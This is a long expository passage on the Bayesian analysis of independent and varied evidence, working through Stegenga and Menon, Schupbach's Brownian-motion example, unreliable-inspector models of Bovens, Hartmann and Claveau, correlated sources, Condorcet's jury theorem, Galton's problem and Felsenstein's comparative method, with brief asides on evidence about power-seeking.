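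One could reply that if the drugs interact, the evidence was never ontically independent. Stegenga and Menon answer that this changes the meaning of the term. We would have to examine the causal details of each case with the hypothesis in mind, and the revised idea would be much closer to conditional independence. This answer seems right, but the examples only show that ontic independence offers no guarantee. Stegenga and Menon admit that their cases are contrived and do not claim that similar ones are common in science.

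### Independent evidence about which cause?

Conditions like 3 and 4 also appear in the common cause principle, the idea behind Salmon's argument about Perrin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, the cause must make each event more probable, and the events must be independent of each other both when the cause is present and when it is absent. But according to the same entry, not every common cause makes its effects independent in this way.

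In *Common Cause Explanation* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober discussed the principle, which he found in Bertrand Russell, Reichenbach and Salmon. He returned to the topic in *Independent Evidence About a Common Cause* (1989). Stegenga and Menon credit his 2008 book *Evidence and Evolution* with the argument that independent likelihood ratios multiply.

Whether two effects provide independent evidence about a common cause depends on which cause we mean, since there may be several in a chain. Alex and Jessie can show this if they both rely on the radio again, but now each of them mishears one forecast in ten. The radio forecasts a storm before 80% of storms and before 20% of calm days. When both friends say that a storm is coming, their reports are evidence about two things:

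| Hypothesis | Likelihood ratio of one report | Likelihood ratio of both | Product of the separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radio forecast a storm | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| A storm is coming | 2.8 | 3.8 | 8.1 |

The reports are fully independent evidence about the forecast, because the friends mishear separately, but not about the weather, because a wrong forecast would mislead both. Asking more friends would make us more certain of what the radio said, but the likelihood ratio for a storm would never exceed 4, the ratio of the forecast itself.

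### Several ways for a hypothesis to be false

Condition 4 is the hardest to meet, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach 2018) illustrates this with Brownian motion. Let H be the hypothesis that invisible movements in the liquid make the grains jiggle. If H is false, the motion might come from something in the grains, such as a life force in pollen. Seeing one kind of pollen move would then make it more probable that other kinds would move too. The observations are therefore not independent given that H is false, so condition 4 fails.

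We can calculate the effect with invented numbers. Suppose each piece of evidence is 80% probable if H is true. If H is false, there is a 20% chance that a rival R is true, and R also makes each piece 80% probable. Under the remaining rivals, each piece is 5% probable. Suppose also that the pieces are independent once we know which of these is true. Then:

P(E1 | not-H) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

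One piece therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. For two pieces, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if H is true, and otherwise:

P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.13

The ratio for both is 0.64/0.13, or about 4.9, although multiplying the separate ratios would have given 16. If H starts at 50%, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Pieces of evidence | H | R | Other rivals | Likelihood ratio for H | What multiplying would give |
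|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% | | |
| One | 80% | 16% | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 83.1% | 16.6% | 0.3% | 4.92 | 16 |
| Three | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.02% | 4.995 | 64 |

The first piece of evidence nearly eliminates the rivals other than R. After that, if H is false, R is probably true, and R makes the second piece likely. The second piece is then 65% probable even if H is false, so its likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.65, or about 1.2.

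More evidence of this kind can never raise the likelihood ratio above 5. To prove this, let r stand for P(R | not-H), and let E stand for all the evidence together, however many pieces there are. Then:

P(E | not-H) = r × P(E | R) + (1 − r) × P(E | other rivals)

The last term can't be negative, so P(E | not-H) is at least r × P(E | R). If R predicts the evidence as well as H does, P(E | R) is equal to P(E | H), which means that P(E | not-H) is at least r × P(E | H). The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not-H), and therefore:

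likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / r

If r is 20%, the limit is 5. The proof doesn't depend on how the pieces of evidence are related. It also gives the limit of 10 for repeated ear readings, and the limit of 100 for Perrin's results if a single mistake might have produced them all.

The limit exists because evidence that is equally probable under H and R cannot change the odds between them. H started out five times as probable as R and remains so after any number of such results. For mesosomes, R would be the hypothesis that the preparation produces such structures. Suppose a biologist in 1960 had thought that, if mesosomes weren't real, there was a 5% chance that the preparation would create the structures in every sample. No number of samples prepared that way could have given a ratio above 20.

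If R predicts the evidence slightly less well than H, the limit rises slowly. If each piece were 70% probable under R instead of 80%, twenty pieces would raise the limit from 5 to about 72. But a single result that is 80% probable under H and 5% probable under R multiplies the odds of H against R by 16. So it is usually better to look for a test where H and R predict different results than to collect more evidence that both predict equally well. The same limit applies to the four bodies of evidence about power-seeking if one rival hypothesis makes all of them as probable as a general tendency to seek power does.

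### Shared assumptions that do no harm

Methods can share some assumptions and still count as independent. Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists ever have two methods with entirely separate theories behind them. They think that sharing a theory does no harm if the theory is very well established, as with wave optics, which explains how a light microscope forms an image. Two instruments that depend on wave optics could in principle agree because the theory is wrong, but hardly anyone would take this possibility seriously. If we can treat the theory as certain, we can leave it out of the Bayesian network. A controversial assumption has to stay in, since the methods may agree only because the assumption is false.

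A mistake in a shared assumption is a rival like R if it would produce all the evidence, so the limit of 1/r applies to it too. If the chance of such a mistake, supposing that H is false, is one in a million, the likelihood ratio can still reach a million, which is enough for almost any purpose.

The more improbable the hypothesis was to begin with, the better established the assumption needs to be. Two people who looked out at dusk can convince us that there was a fox in the garden, but we would need more than their word to believe there was a unicorn. If the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000. That could still raise a hypothesis from even odds to a probability of 99.9%, but a hypothesis that began with odds of 100,000 to 1 against it would never get above about 1%.

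### Ruling out one rival at a time

Schupbach thinks that we should stop defining varied evidence in terms of independence. His *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (2015) argued that such definitions do not explain how scientists support a hypothesis H by showing that a result is robust, meaning that it persists when they change their methods. He proposed an alternative based on Horwich's idea of eliminating rival hypotheses. In a later paper, a new way of detecting a result adds variety if it can distinguish H from a rival that the earlier ways did not rule out. We should expect to get the result again if H is true, but not if the rival is true.

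His main example is the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was examining pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* in water when he noticed that the grains were moving. He checked that currents and evaporation were not responsible. He and later scientists then eliminated other explanations by changing what they put in the water:

| What they saw moving | Explanation that this counted against |
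|---|---|
| Pollen of other plants | The unusual size and shape of the *Clarkia* grains |
| Organic material other than pollen | A sexual drive in pollen |
| Powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx | A life force in organic matter |

In the following decades, physicists found that the motion continued when they changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, though it did depend on the grains' size and the liquid's temperature. Perrin concluded that the motion must come from movements inside the liquid.

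Most of these experiments were hardly varied by Hacking's standard, since they often used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the grains. They also fail William Wimsatt's weaker requirement, that the methods be liable to go wrong independently. If three methods each mislead us one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will mislead us together only one time in a thousand. But a fault in how Brown suspended pollen could also have affected his experiments with minerals. Schupbach argues that Perrin was nevertheless right to treat the experiments as varied, because they differed in the respects that mattered for eliminating the other explanations.

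Schupbach also works out how much each step adds. Suppose the new result is nearly certain if H is true and nearly impossible if the rival is true. The rival is then eliminated, and its probability goes to the remaining explanations. H therefore gains more if the rival was plausible. In the example above, R had a probability of 16.6% after two pieces of evidence, so a result that eliminated R would raise H from 83.1% to 99.7%. If R had been nearly eliminated already, the same result would hardly change the probability of H.

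Rivals may also be compatible with H. The grains might have moved partly because of a life force and partly because of the liquid. Schupbach treats two explanations as competitors if, once we accept one, the evidence no longer gives us a reason to accept the other. Eliminating a compatible rival also rules out some of the ways H could be true, so it does not automatically make H more probable. Schupbach argues that it usually does, because the evidence supports H more strongly when there is no other explanation for it.

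His account also helps to explain something that definitions based on independence miss, which is that evidence can be better than independent. Suppose that each piece of evidence has a different rival explanation. If H is false, there is a 20% chance of a rival that makes the first piece 80% probable and the second 5% probable, and a 20% chance of another rival that does the reverse. Everything else makes both pieces 5% probable. One piece still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but two have a ratio of about 37:

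| If H is false | One piece of evidence | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One rival explains both pieces | 4 | 4.9 |
| The pieces are independent (condition 4) | 4 | 16 |
| A different rival explains each piece | 4 | 37 |

In the last row, condition 4 fails because each piece of evidence counts against the rival hypothesis that could explain the other. Two experiments can have this relationship even if they look alike, and coming from different sciences doesn't guarantee it.

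### The dispute over condition 4

Stegenga and Menon reply to Schupbach's argument, which they read before publication. They find it compelling as an objection to relying on condition 4 alone, but their account requires all four conditions, which together guarantee that two pieces of evidence confirm a hypothesis more than one does. This doesn't answer Schupbach's claim that condition 4 is false in the cases where scientists most clearly have varied evidence, because a guarantee for evidence that meets all four conditions doesn't explain why evidence that fails one of them is also convincing. Stegenga and Menon also say that experimenters may not often be able to tell whether the conditions hold.

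Both sides agree that conditional independence does not explain the special force people attribute to agreement between different methods. Stegenga and Menon distinguish raising the probability that something exists from justifying the belief that it does. Their four conditions guarantee some increase in probability, but it may be small. This counts against Salmon's argument that the agreement Perrin found would be a miracle if there were no molecules. Near certainty also requires knowing that the agreement would not have occurred under any plausible rival hypothesis.

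Schupbach's account makes this requirement explicit, but it depends on which rival explanations people have thought of. His formula includes a catch-all for explanations that nobody has named, but nobody can design an experiment specifically to rule those out. A biologist who suspected the microscope but not the preparation would have regarded a second microscope as the right way to vary the evidence for mesosomes. Ontic independence is therefore valuable, though it guarantees nothing, because changing the instrument, the preparation and the material together may eliminate an explanation that nobody had considered.

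## When does more varied evidence confirm less?

In the La Jolla murder case, two clues cancelled out because of a hidden connection between the facts. Varied evidence can also confirm less without such a connection, if we aren't sure whether to trust the source that reports the facts. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, took the thesis to mean that positive results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from one. The thesis is false in some models, though it sounds obvious.

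### An inspector who may not have looked

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe evidence with four kinds of variable. We can illustrate them with a family who move into an old house, wonder whether it has mice, and hire an inspector:

- The hypothesis is that the house has mice.
- A testable consequence is something that is more probable if the hypothesis is true, such as droppings in the kitchen.
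- The report is the inspector's answer when the family asks whether there are droppings.
- The reliability variable represents whether the inspector actually looked.

In the Bayesian network, arrows run from the mice to the droppings, from the droppings to the report, and from the inspector's reliability to the report. No arrow joins the mice to the inspector's reliability, so the two are independent until he reports.

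A reliable inspector looks and reports what he finds. Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable source as a randomiser, so the unreliable inspector doesn't look, and each time anyone asks, he says yes or no by chance. Suppose for now that mice always leave droppings in the kitchen and nothing else does, so a reliable report settles the question. Suppose also that the house has a 50% chance of having mice, that only one inspector in five looks, and that the others say yes one time in five. Once an inspector has said yes, the family can ask him to check again or hire another:

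| What the family hears | Probability that at least one inspector looked | Probability of mice |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector says yes | 38% | 69% |
| The same inspector says yes twice | 76% | 88% |
| Two inspectors each say yes | 67% | 84% |

If anyone looked, the house has mice. If nobody did, the answers are no evidence either way, and the probability of mice is still 50%. The probability of mice is therefore the probability that someone looked (the middle column) plus half of what remains. Asking the same inspector twice gives stronger confirmation here than asking two inspectors, because his second yes is good evidence that he looks, which makes his first yes more credible too. An inspector who guesses would say yes twice only one time in 25. With two inspectors, each yes is evidence only that the inspector who gave it looked.

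In symbols, let r be the probability that a source is reliable and α the probability that an unreliable source says yes. The likelihood ratios for two positive reports are then:

same source twice: 1 + r / (α² × (1 − r))

two independent sources: (1 + r / (α × (1 − r)))²

These are 7.25 and 5.06 in the example. The same source does better exactly when (1 − α) × (1 − r), the probability that a source is unreliable and will say no, is more than a half. So a repeat report confirms more only if we thought, before hearing anything, that the source would probably say no without looking. This happens in about 15% of the possible combinations of r and α, and never when a source is at least 50% likely to be reliable.

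### Random or biased?

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, accepts the mathematics but objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave as Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes. He imagines someone who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits raise French unemployment, but who mistakenly calculates the correlation between the prices of two kinds of fish at a market in Rotterdam. This source is unreliable because its result has nothing to do with unemployment. The computer will give the same answer every time it repeats the calculation, whereas the model implies that the second answer might differ from the first.

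Real experiments can have the same problem. In 2011 physicists working on the OPERA experiment announced that they had apparently measured neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, travelling faster than light. Claveau points out that getting the same result again with exactly the same equipment would not have persuaded other physicists, because they suspected that something in the equipment was causing the error. The official explanation was indeed a defect in the detector.

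Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias. An unreliable source now gives either only positive reports or only negative ones, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and α becomes the probability that its bias is towards positive reports. Such a bias could arise if researchers reanalyse their data until they get the answer they want, or falsify results to please a sponsor. It could also arise if a drug affects laboratory animals through a mechanism that humans lack, since every experiment on those animals would then mislead us in the same direction.

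If the inspectors who don't look are biased in this way, an inspector who has said yes once is certain to say yes again, so his second yes leaves the probability of mice at 69%. A yes from another inspector still raises it to 84%. Claveau proved that this holds in general. A second report from the same source adds nothing, so the likelihood ratio stays at its value for one report. Two independent sources give the square of that value, which is larger because the value is above 1. The variety-of-evidence thesis therefore avoids Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample, as long as there is some chance that the sources are reliable.

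The two models suit different doubts about a source's reliability. Agreement between two readings is a good sign if the doubt is whether a thermometer has a loose battery that makes its readings jump about, but it doesn't help if the doubt is whether the thermometer always reads two degrees high. Neither model quite fits the second case, because both assume that an unreliable source provides no information, and a thermometer with a constant error is still useful to anyone who knows the error and can subtract it. Claveau sets such calibration errors aside.

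### A second inspector or a second sign?

So far, the example has assumed that droppings settle whether there are mice, but a testable consequence is usually only a clue. Claveau and Grenier therefore combine their two kinds of variety, in the source and in the consequence tested, into four structures. They keep Claveau's biased sources and describe each consequence by two numbers. Its *sensitivity*, p, is the probability that it occurs if the hypothesis is true. Its *specificity*, 1 − q, is the probability that it does not occur if the hypothesis is false, so q is the probability that it occurs in that case.

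Suppose that droppings turn up in 33% of kitchens in houses with mice and in 1% of kitchens in houses without them, perhaps because some droppings are old. The same percentages apply to gnawed cables in the attic, and the two signs are conditionally independent. Let b stand for α × (1 − r), the probability that an inspector always says yes. If one inspector gives both reports, and both are positive, the likelihood ratios are:

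same sign twice: (p × r + b) / (q × r + b)

two different signs: (p² × r + b) / (q² × r + b)

If two independent inspectors report on different signs, the ratio is the square of the ratio for a single report. If they report on the same sign, the ratio is (p × s + b²) / (q × s + b²), where s = r² + 2rb is the probability that at least one inspector looks and neither always says no.

Claveau and Grenier work through a case where the hypothesis starts at 50%, r is 0.75 and α is 0.33, along with the percentages for the signs above. Then b is 0.0825. One inspector who reports the same sign twice gives a ratio of 0.33/0.09, or 3.7. If he reports two different signs, the ratio is 0.164/0.083, or 2.0. The probabilities of mice are:

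| | Both reports on droppings | One on droppings, one on cables |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 79% | 67% |
| Two inspectors | 94% | 93% |

A single report of droppings would also have given 79%. So if the inspector who reported droppings now reports gnawed cables as well, the family should become *less* confident that they have mice. We can see why by following 20,000 houses, half of which have mice:

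| What is the case | Houses at the start | Left after he reports droppings | Left after he reports droppings again | Left after he reports cables instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, and the inspector looks | 7,500 | 2,475 | 2,475 | 817 |
| Mice, and he always says yes | 825 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
| No mice, and he looks | 7,500 | 75 | 75 | 1 |
| No mice, and he always says yes | 825 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
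| He always says no | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of mice | 50% | 79% | 79% | 67% |
| Probability that he always says yes | 8% | 39% | 39% | 67% |

An inspector who looks will find gnawed cables in only a third of the houses that have mice, even if he has already found droppings there, whereas an inspector who always says yes will report them every time. Two positive reports therefore raise the probability that the inspector says yes regardless from 39% to 67%. If he does, his reports are not evidence of mice, and the chance of mice goes back to 50%. Someone who finds power-seeking in every organism, firm and AI agent could be suspected of the same thing.

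Bovens and Hartmann include calibration among their strategies for dealing with unreliable instruments, and it would help the family more than a second sign. The family could ask the inspector about droppings in a cupboard they have just cleaned. If he says no, he is not an inspector who always says yes. That leaves only the 2,475 houses with mice and the 75 without them, and the probability of mice rises to 97%.

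### How often does this happen?

Claveau and Grenier proved that two reports from independent inspectors always confirm the hypothesis more than two reports from one inspector, whether the reports concern the same sign or different signs. Two inspectors reporting on different signs also always confirm it more than one inspector reporting twice on the same sign. The thesis that more varied evidence confirms more fails when we vary only the signs.

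When one source gives both reports, two different consequences confirm more strongly than one exactly when:

r × p × q + b × (p + q − 1) > 0

Only the term p + q − 1 can be negative, and it is negative when p is less than 1 − q. So one consequence can do better than two only if its specificity exceeds its sensitivity. In the example, the droppings have a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 33%, and the left-hand side is about −0.05.

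A report on a different sign protects against the chance that droppings were there without mice. In the example, asking about cables eliminates 74 of the 75 mouse-free houses where an inspector who looked found droppings. But it also eliminates 1,658 houses where an inspector who looked had correctly found evidence of mice. If droppings occurred in 90% of houses with mice and 20% of houses without them, misleading droppings would be far more common. The probability of mice would then be 77% if one inspector reported droppings twice, and 86% if he reported droppings and cables.

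Higher specificity is necessary for the reversal but not sufficient. Claveau and Grenier calculated that, across all admissible values of p, q, r and α, testing one consequence twice confirms more strongly than testing two in 28% of cases if the source is shared, and in 18% if the sources are independent. The reversal can occur even when the source is trustworthy, because for any values of r and α there are consequences for which a shared source confirms more strongly by reporting twice on the same one.

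These percentages are shares of the possible combinations of values. They would be the probabilities of meeting the problem in practice only if every combination were equally likely. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests which found that specificity exceeds sensitivity more often than the reverse. If the same is true of scientific predictions, the problem could come up more often than the percentages suggest.

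### Partly independent sources

Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. Another group of physicists, ICARUS, measured the speed of neutrinos with its own detector but used the same neutrino beam as OPERA. A fault in the beam could therefore have misled both groups, though a fault in OPERA's detector could not have affected ICARUS's measurement.

Claveau measured the independence of two sources on a scale, δ, from 0 for a fully shared source to 1 for two fully independent ones. If each source has probability r of being reliable, the probability that both are reliable is r^(1 + δ), which falls from r to r² as δ goes from 0 to 1. The probabilities that both are biased towards yes, or both towards no, follow the same rule. Claveau found that more independence could then sometimes mean less confirmation, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. He suggested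 that the thesis that more varied evidence confirms more might rest on the assumption that sources are more trustworthy than that.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the scale is at fault because it produces negative probabilities for some values. If each source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and unreliable sources are 90% likely to be biased towards yes, then at δ = 0.2 the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is biased towards yes is about −0.03%.

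Landes proposes varying independence linearly between the two extremes, which amounts to treating the sources as fully independent with some probability λ and otherwise fully shared. On this scale, more independence always increases confirmation in Claveau's model. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, it reduces confirmation only where a single source already confirms more than two fully independent ones.

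Some of Claveau's counterexamples involve no negative probabilities, and Landes attributes these to the peculiar path that the scale follows. A calculation supports this. Suppose that each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, that unreliable sources are 80% likely to be biased towards yes, and that the hypothesis starts at 50%. Two positive reports raise it to 51.6% if the source is fully shared, to 51.2% at δ = 0.3, and to 53.2% if the sources are independent. But at δ = 0.3 the scale pairs sources in an odd way that partial independence does not require. A reliable source is nearly three times as likely to be paired with a source biased towards no as with one biased towards yes, even though a bias towards yes is four times as common.

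Landes does not claim to have proved the thesis. He considered only two reports at a time, and he thinks other scales deserve study. He also notes that the inconsistency reappears in Claveau and Grenier's work on degrees of variety. They concluded that slightly more varied consequences fail to increase confirmation at more than a quarter of the points in their model, a figure that now looks doubtful. The mouse example and the figures of 28% and 18% don't depend on the scale, so the inconsistency doesn't affect them.

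### Sources that make ordinary mistakes

In all these models, a reliable source never makes a mistake and an unreliable one is uninformative. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) changes both assumptions. Its reliable source makes random errors. Its biased source reports positively more often than a reliable one would, whether or not the hypothesis is true, but can still report negatively.

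If even reliable sources make random errors, a long run of agreement is suspicious. Suppose that a drug works and that an unbiased trial has an 80% chance of detecting this. Ten unbiased trials would all be positive only about 11% of the time, so ten positive results out of ten suggest that something other than the drug is producing them. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, however, a reliable source never errs and an unreliable one guesses, so a long run of agreement can only raise the probability that the source is reliable.

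The thesis still fails in Osimani and Landes's model, but under a narrower condition. Two reports from one source confirm more than reports from two sources only if a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than a reliable one. It makes no difference how probable the bias is. For example, suppose that an unbiased trial detects a drug that works 80% of the time and wrongly reports success for 5% of drugs that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. Suppose that a trial biased by its sponsor always reports success if the drug works. Its ratio is above 16 only if it wrongly reports success less than 6.25% of the time. (Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, give 21% for this example, because they swap the two kinds of error.)

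By definition, the biased trial must also wrongly report success more than 5% of the time, so in this example there is very little room for the thesis to fail. Suppose that half of all trials are biased:

| How often a biased trial wrongly reports success | Likelihood ratio of two positive reports from one source | Likelihood ratio of positive reports from two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 269 | 268 |
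| 30% | 18 | 26 |

At 6%, the biased trial is the better test, since it never misses a drug that works and is almost as good at rejecting one that doesn't. The repeat confirms more because two successes from one source make it more probable that the source is of this kind. Few people would call such a trial biased, and Osimani and Landes find that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, which they take to be those where biased sources are very biased. They also report that it fails over a smaller area than in the earlier models, but Landes warns that such areas are hard to compare because the models assign probabilities differently.

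### When to trust the rule of thumb

Claveau and Grenier's rule of thumb is safer for varied sources than for varied consequences. If a source may be strongly biased, consulting a second source with separate reasons for error is better than consulting the first one again. The main exception is a source whose errors are random and which we expect to give negative reports without good reason. If it unexpectedly gives a positive report, it is worth consulting again.

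Testing a different consequence through the same source is riskier. It helps most if the first consequence could easily have occurred even if the hypothesis were false, and if we have good reason to trust the source. It can backfire if each consequence is improbable even when the hypothesis is true, because a source that reports all of them starts to look as though it would report anything. In that case, the family should pay for another inspector or, if they can't afford one, ask their current inspector a question whose answer they already know is no.

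## How much are many correlated sources worth?

Many groups of sources are only partly independent, like the two neutrino experiments that shared a beam. We can often calculate such a group's effective number of sources, which is the number of fully independent sources that would be equally informative. This number can be surprisingly small.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose visitors to a fair guess the weight of a pumpkin and are typically wrong by 2 kilograms. Averaging their guesses helps because some people guess too high and others too low. But if the pumpkin is hollower than it looks, everyone will tend to guess too high, and averaging can't remove that error.

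Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, σ², which is the average squared error and is 4 for a single guess here. The correlation between two people's errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of guesses has the same correlation, the sum of n errors has a variance of nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives:

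variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent guesses has a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
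| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the correlation at the fair is 0.5, half the variance of each guess comes from a shared error. The average of a hundred guesses is then typically wrong by 1.4 kilograms, compared with 0.2 if the guesses were independent. The shared error limits how accurate the average can be, however many guesses are added, just as a rival hypothesis that predicts all the evidence limits how much support the evidence can give. The formula applies to any sources with correlated errors, including AI models trained on similar text.

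The effective number also applies to likelihood ratios if the errors are normally distributed. The logarithms of these ratios add up when the evidence is independent. For ten guesses with a correlation of 0.5, the log-likelihood ratio favoring the true weight over a false one is, on average, 1.8 times that of one guess.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources, such as forecasters, whose errors depend on one another, mainly when those errors are normally distributed. They found that the limit on the combined precision of such sources tends to be "remarkably low". The value of each further source can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number can be worth much less than perfect information. At the fair, ten guesses reduce the variance from 4 to 2.2, and ninety more reduce it only to 2.02. Someone who wanted to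 know the weight should therefore pay very little for the eleventh guess.

However, when some sources are more accurate than others, correlation does not always make them less valuable. Suppose that Ann is typically wrong by 1 kilogram and Ben by 2. If their errors are independent, the best combination of their guesses is worth 1.25 guesses from Ann. If the correlation is 0.5, Ben adds nothing. But if it is 0.8, the pair is worth 1.25 again, because Ben tends to make larger versions of Ann's mistakes. If Ann guesses 20 kilograms and Ben guesses 23, both have probably guessed too high, and the best estimate is 19.

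To use this trick, one has to know the correlation fairly accurately, because the effective number is sensitive to it. A hundred sources are worth 50 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, but only 17 if it is 0.05. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested several ways of asking people to estimate correlations. Asking for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than working it out from answers to other questions. Experience with the quantities and training both helped somewhat.

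### Voters who see the same evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and the votes are independent given the right answer. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

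Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, ask what would make opinions independent in this way. They use Bayesian networks whose arrows run from causes to effects. Opinions are independent given the truth if no opinion influences another and the truth is the only thing that influences more than one of them. This condition is demanding. If sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more probable that the weather is sunny, and therefore that the other jurors will acquit, even if we already know whether the defendant is guilty.

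One remedy is to treat opinions as independent only once we know everything that influences more than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that opinions are then independent if none influences another. But this doesn't always tell us how often a majority is right, because the truth may not be among the common influences. For example, jurors may suspect a defendant of murder because he bought cyanide. The purchase makes the murder easier and the jurors more suspicious, but the murder doesn't affect their opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume that opinions are independent once we know both the truth and all the common influences, which together they call the problem.

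Some problems are hard, meaning that the shared evidence is misleading and each voter is probably wrong. For example, all the witnesses at a trial might lie, or a team of doctors might rely on a pregnancy test that gives the wrong result. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, each voter has a probability p, above 50%, of being right about an easy problem and 1 − p of being right about a hard one. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. In both cases the table compares, voters are right 60% of the time overall. In the last column, one problem in ten is hard and p is 62.5%.

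| Number of voters | Correct majority if votes are independent given the truth | Correct majority if shared evidence misleads on one problem in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Shared evidence makes hardly any difference to how accurate a committee of eleven is, so the committee's record would give little warning of how a much larger group would do. A thousand voters can show almost for certain what the shared evidence suggests, but they can't correct that evidence if it is misleading.

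A larger group can even do worse than one person. Suppose that 70% of problems are easy, and each voter is right about 95% of the easy ones but only 45% of the hard ones. One voter is then right 80% of the time, while the majority of a very large group is right 70% of the time. Adding voters helps in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem because they assume that voters are as likely to be wrong about a hard problem as right about an easy one, and that most problems are easy. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions.

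Sources' errors can also be correlated even when their opinions are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine two agents, each watching one of two suspects at opposite ends of a town. The suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon, and each agent predicts a meeting if his own suspect leaves. If each suspect leaves half the time, independently of the other, each agent is right 75% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, both would be right 56% of the time, but they are both right only 50% of the time. They are never both wrong, so whenever they agree they are right.

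### Peoples who borrow customs

The question of how many cases really count came up in anthropology in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor collected the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and counted which customs occurred together. In about thirty of these peoples, parents took a name from their child, so that a man might be known as "father of Mary". In fourteen of those, husbands also ceremonially avoided their wives' relatives, where Tylor calculated that chance would have produced about four such cases. He took customs that recurred together as evidence of causes acting on all of humanity.

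The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience when Tylor presented this work, objected that some of the peoples might have got their customs from a common source (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, 1889). If so, Tylor had counted copies of one original as separate cases. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

Copying could make a large difference. Suppose chance produces four cases on average. If the peoples are independent, chance will produce fourteen or more only about once in 13,000 times. But if customs spread so that peoples come in groups of seven that share all their customs, the fourteen cases are only two groups, where chance would produce 0.57 on average. Chance will produce two or more groups about one time in nine, so the fourteen cases would be very weak evidence.

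Tylor had also made a successful prediction. He thought that avoiding a wife's relatives was connected with living among them. The Kurnai people of Australia avoided a wife's relatives although couples lived with the husband's family, so he suggested to Alfred Howitt, an expert on Australian peoples, that further enquiry would show Australian husbands had once lived with their wives' families. Howitt looked into it and agreed. This shows that the customs tend to go together, but they would also go together if people had borrowed them as a set. Later anthropologists tried to exclude borrowed customs by discarding cases that were too near similar ones.

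### Species that share ancestors

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. To find out whether large bodies go with large brains, they used to measure many species and test the correlation as though each species were an independent data point. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that related species are similar partly because they inherited the same traits.

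Felsenstein imagined measuring two traits in forty species, made up of two groups of twenty close relatives. Within each group, the traits are unrelated. But the groups differ in their averages for both traits, so a plot of all forty species shows a statistically significant relationship. Since a straight line always fits two points, the difference between two groups can't be evidence that the traits are related. Felsenstein calculated that the plot contains "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points". The formula for correlated errors would also give 3 if species in the same group had a correlation of about 0.65.

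Choosing species at random doesn't solve the problem. If two ancestral species each gave rise to a hundred nearly identical ones, a biologist who picked fifty of the two hundred would in effect still be studying only two. Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences between related species. The difference between two seal species depends only on what has happened since their lineages separated, and the same is true of two bat species, so the two differences are independent even though the species themselves are not.

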